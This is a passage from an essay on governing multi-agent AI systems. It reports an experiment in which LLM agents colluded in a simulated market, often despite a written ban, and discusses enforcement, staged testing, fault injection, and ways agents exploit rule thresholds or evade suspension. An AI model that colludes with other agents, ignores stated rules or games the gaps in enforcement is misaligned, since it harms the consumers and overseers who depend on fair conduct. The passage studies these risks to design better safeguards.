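This gives 0.54 for the competitive split and 0.89 for the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far concentration and specialisation exceeded their competitive levels, then graded each run for collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

They used three models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings. Each set of rules had 90 runs.

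| Rules | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion | Averages of the six pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% | 2.80 to 3.60 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 3.02 | 44.4% | 2.40 to 3.60 |
| Public rules with enforcement | 1.82 | 5.6% | 1.53 to 2.07 |

The worst pairing with enforcement did better than the best pairing without it, so enforcement mattered more here than the choice among these three models. The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The researchers adjusted the size of the fines and other settings in trial runs, but settled on final values before collecting these results.

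Making the rules public was not enough to make the agents comply. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, ranging from 35% to 100% of a round's profit. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. That may be soon enough in a market that can recover, but it would be too late to prevent irreversible harm such as the deletion of a database.

The experiment could make the enforced rules look more effective than they were, because the Oracle looked for the same concentration and specialisation that determined the grade. If both firms cut output to raise prices but shared each product equally, the HHI would be 0.50, below the competitive level, and the run would get a grade of 0. The Oracle also checked for outputs that stayed suspiciously alike, which might catch this, but the grade would not show it. Total profits fell by 16% with enforcement,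 which suggests less collusion, though part of the fall may come from the fines themselves.

The agents also received more information under enforcement. Each round they read their own standing, their rival's standing and advice to diversify across products, while agents under the written ban read the same text every time. A trial with these notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

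### Testing the whole arrangement

An organisation can't assume that rules which work in this market would work for its own agents, so it needs to test those agents together. In their 2025 guide, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do. The office might start with invented suppliers, then let the agents prepare real orders that nobody sends, and then let them place orders of up to £100. Reid and colleagues also recommend combining simulations with records of real work, comparisons with a baseline, and deliberate attacks. A result is more credible if several imperfect methods support it than if only one does.

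Testing agents together can reveal preferences that none of them shows alone. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded agents for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no member had shown that preference individually.

The memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution calls for sandboxes in which evaluators look for conflict, collusion and attempts by other systems to manipulate an agent. Conflict and collusion require more than one agent, so a test of a single agent would miss them. The memo argues for building such tests but doesn't report results from any.

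Reid and colleagues also recommend fault injection, which means planting faults deliberately so that rare problems are easier to study. If a misleading calendar entry appears in 1% of ordinary runs, 1,000 runs will contain only about ten. Testers who plant the entry in all 1,000 can estimate much more accurately how often agents order without approval when it is present. To calculate an overall failure rate, they also need records of how common such entries are in real work. Testers can't plant a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can compare two sets of rules fairly by planting the same faults under both.

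### Ninety boats turn back

Rules for the agents' environment may also be needed to keep well-behaved agents from losing out. Bariach (2026), writing with Harry Law in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, describes a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning of whales. Ninety turn back and the other ten return with a catch, which leads Bariach and Law to ask how many will turn back next time.

Bariach and Law argue that human society gives people reasons for restraint, such as law and reputation, that agents so far lack. They consider training safe agents essential but not sufficient, because well-behaved agents can still produce bad results together, and some agents in any open environment will not be well behaved. They therefore want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in the agents themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* likewise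 recommends both training agents to cooperate and acting on the wider ecosystem.

The boat example illustrates an incentive but is not evidence of how agents behave. The market experiment provides some, because enforcement changed what its profit-seeking agents did. By the same formula, a harbourmaster who catches one boat in five would need to set the fine at five times the profit from the catch or more. The essay's analogy of waters without a harbourmaster fits open networks much better than a single office, where the manager can already switch off any agent.

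### Objections and replies

These simulated institutions are simple enough that researchers can change the rules while keeping the agents the same, but critics can fairly call them too simple. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their market has no contracts and no firms that enter or leave. All of the government results come from one simulator, whose game master may have influenced them. Such trials are therefore more useful for choosing between rules than for forecasting how often a rule will fail in practice.

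Enforcers can also make mistakes. If a regulator had fined agents based on Gemini's flags in the corruption study, nearly one in five fines would have been unjustified. The Oracle used fixed calculations instead of a language model, and its designers chose to let it miss some violations so that it would accuse fewer innocent firms. The Controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence of coordination had not lasted long enough.

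Agents can learn from public rules how far they can go. To regain good standing in the market, for example, a firm needed an HHI of no more than 0.65, which would still allow it 77% of a product's sales. Designers can tighten such a limit, but agents may then find another gap. An enforcer that can suspend agents is also a target for attack or corruption. A permanent public log helps outsiders discover abuse, but only after it has happened. Baronchelli would divide powers among several institutions, as financial markets do, so that one captured body could not control everything.

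People who lose out may not notice, so complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring. Baronchelli describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents traded goods for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken bicycle sold for $38 with a weaker agent and $65 with a stronger one. Yet participants with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as those with stronger agents did.

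The time and work required are a stronger objection to testing a full system than to running small simulations. The 180 runs in the corruption study took up to five minutes each, so running them one after another would take up to about 15 hours. But they left wide margins of error, and halving those margins would take about four times as many runs. Building a realistic copy of an office would take far more work, and its results could go out of date with the next model, as the results for teams did in the sepsis experiments. Controls outside the model need less retesting. The office can check that its payment system still rejects unapproved orders without repeating every simulation. A sanction needs more retesting, because a new model may respond to it differently.

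The hardest objection is that nobody can impose rules on an open network. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with no one able to settle disputes between the platforms. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests maritime law as a model because it creates duties among states that share the seas but have no common ruler. The comparison has limits because ships have to enter ports, where officials can inspect them, whereas an operator can move an agent to another server in minutes.

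Agents still need services such as marketplaces, banks and cloud computing, and these can set conditions for entry. But if a suspended agent can rejoin at once under a new name, S is close to zero and even perfect detection will not deter it. A marketplace could solve this by tying each agent to a verified owner, or by requiring a deposit larger than the likely gain from cheating. The memo also proposes liability, insurance and purchasing standards, which put pressure on the owner instead of the agent. None of these measures affects an agent whose owner is anonymous and which uses only services that set no conditions for entry.
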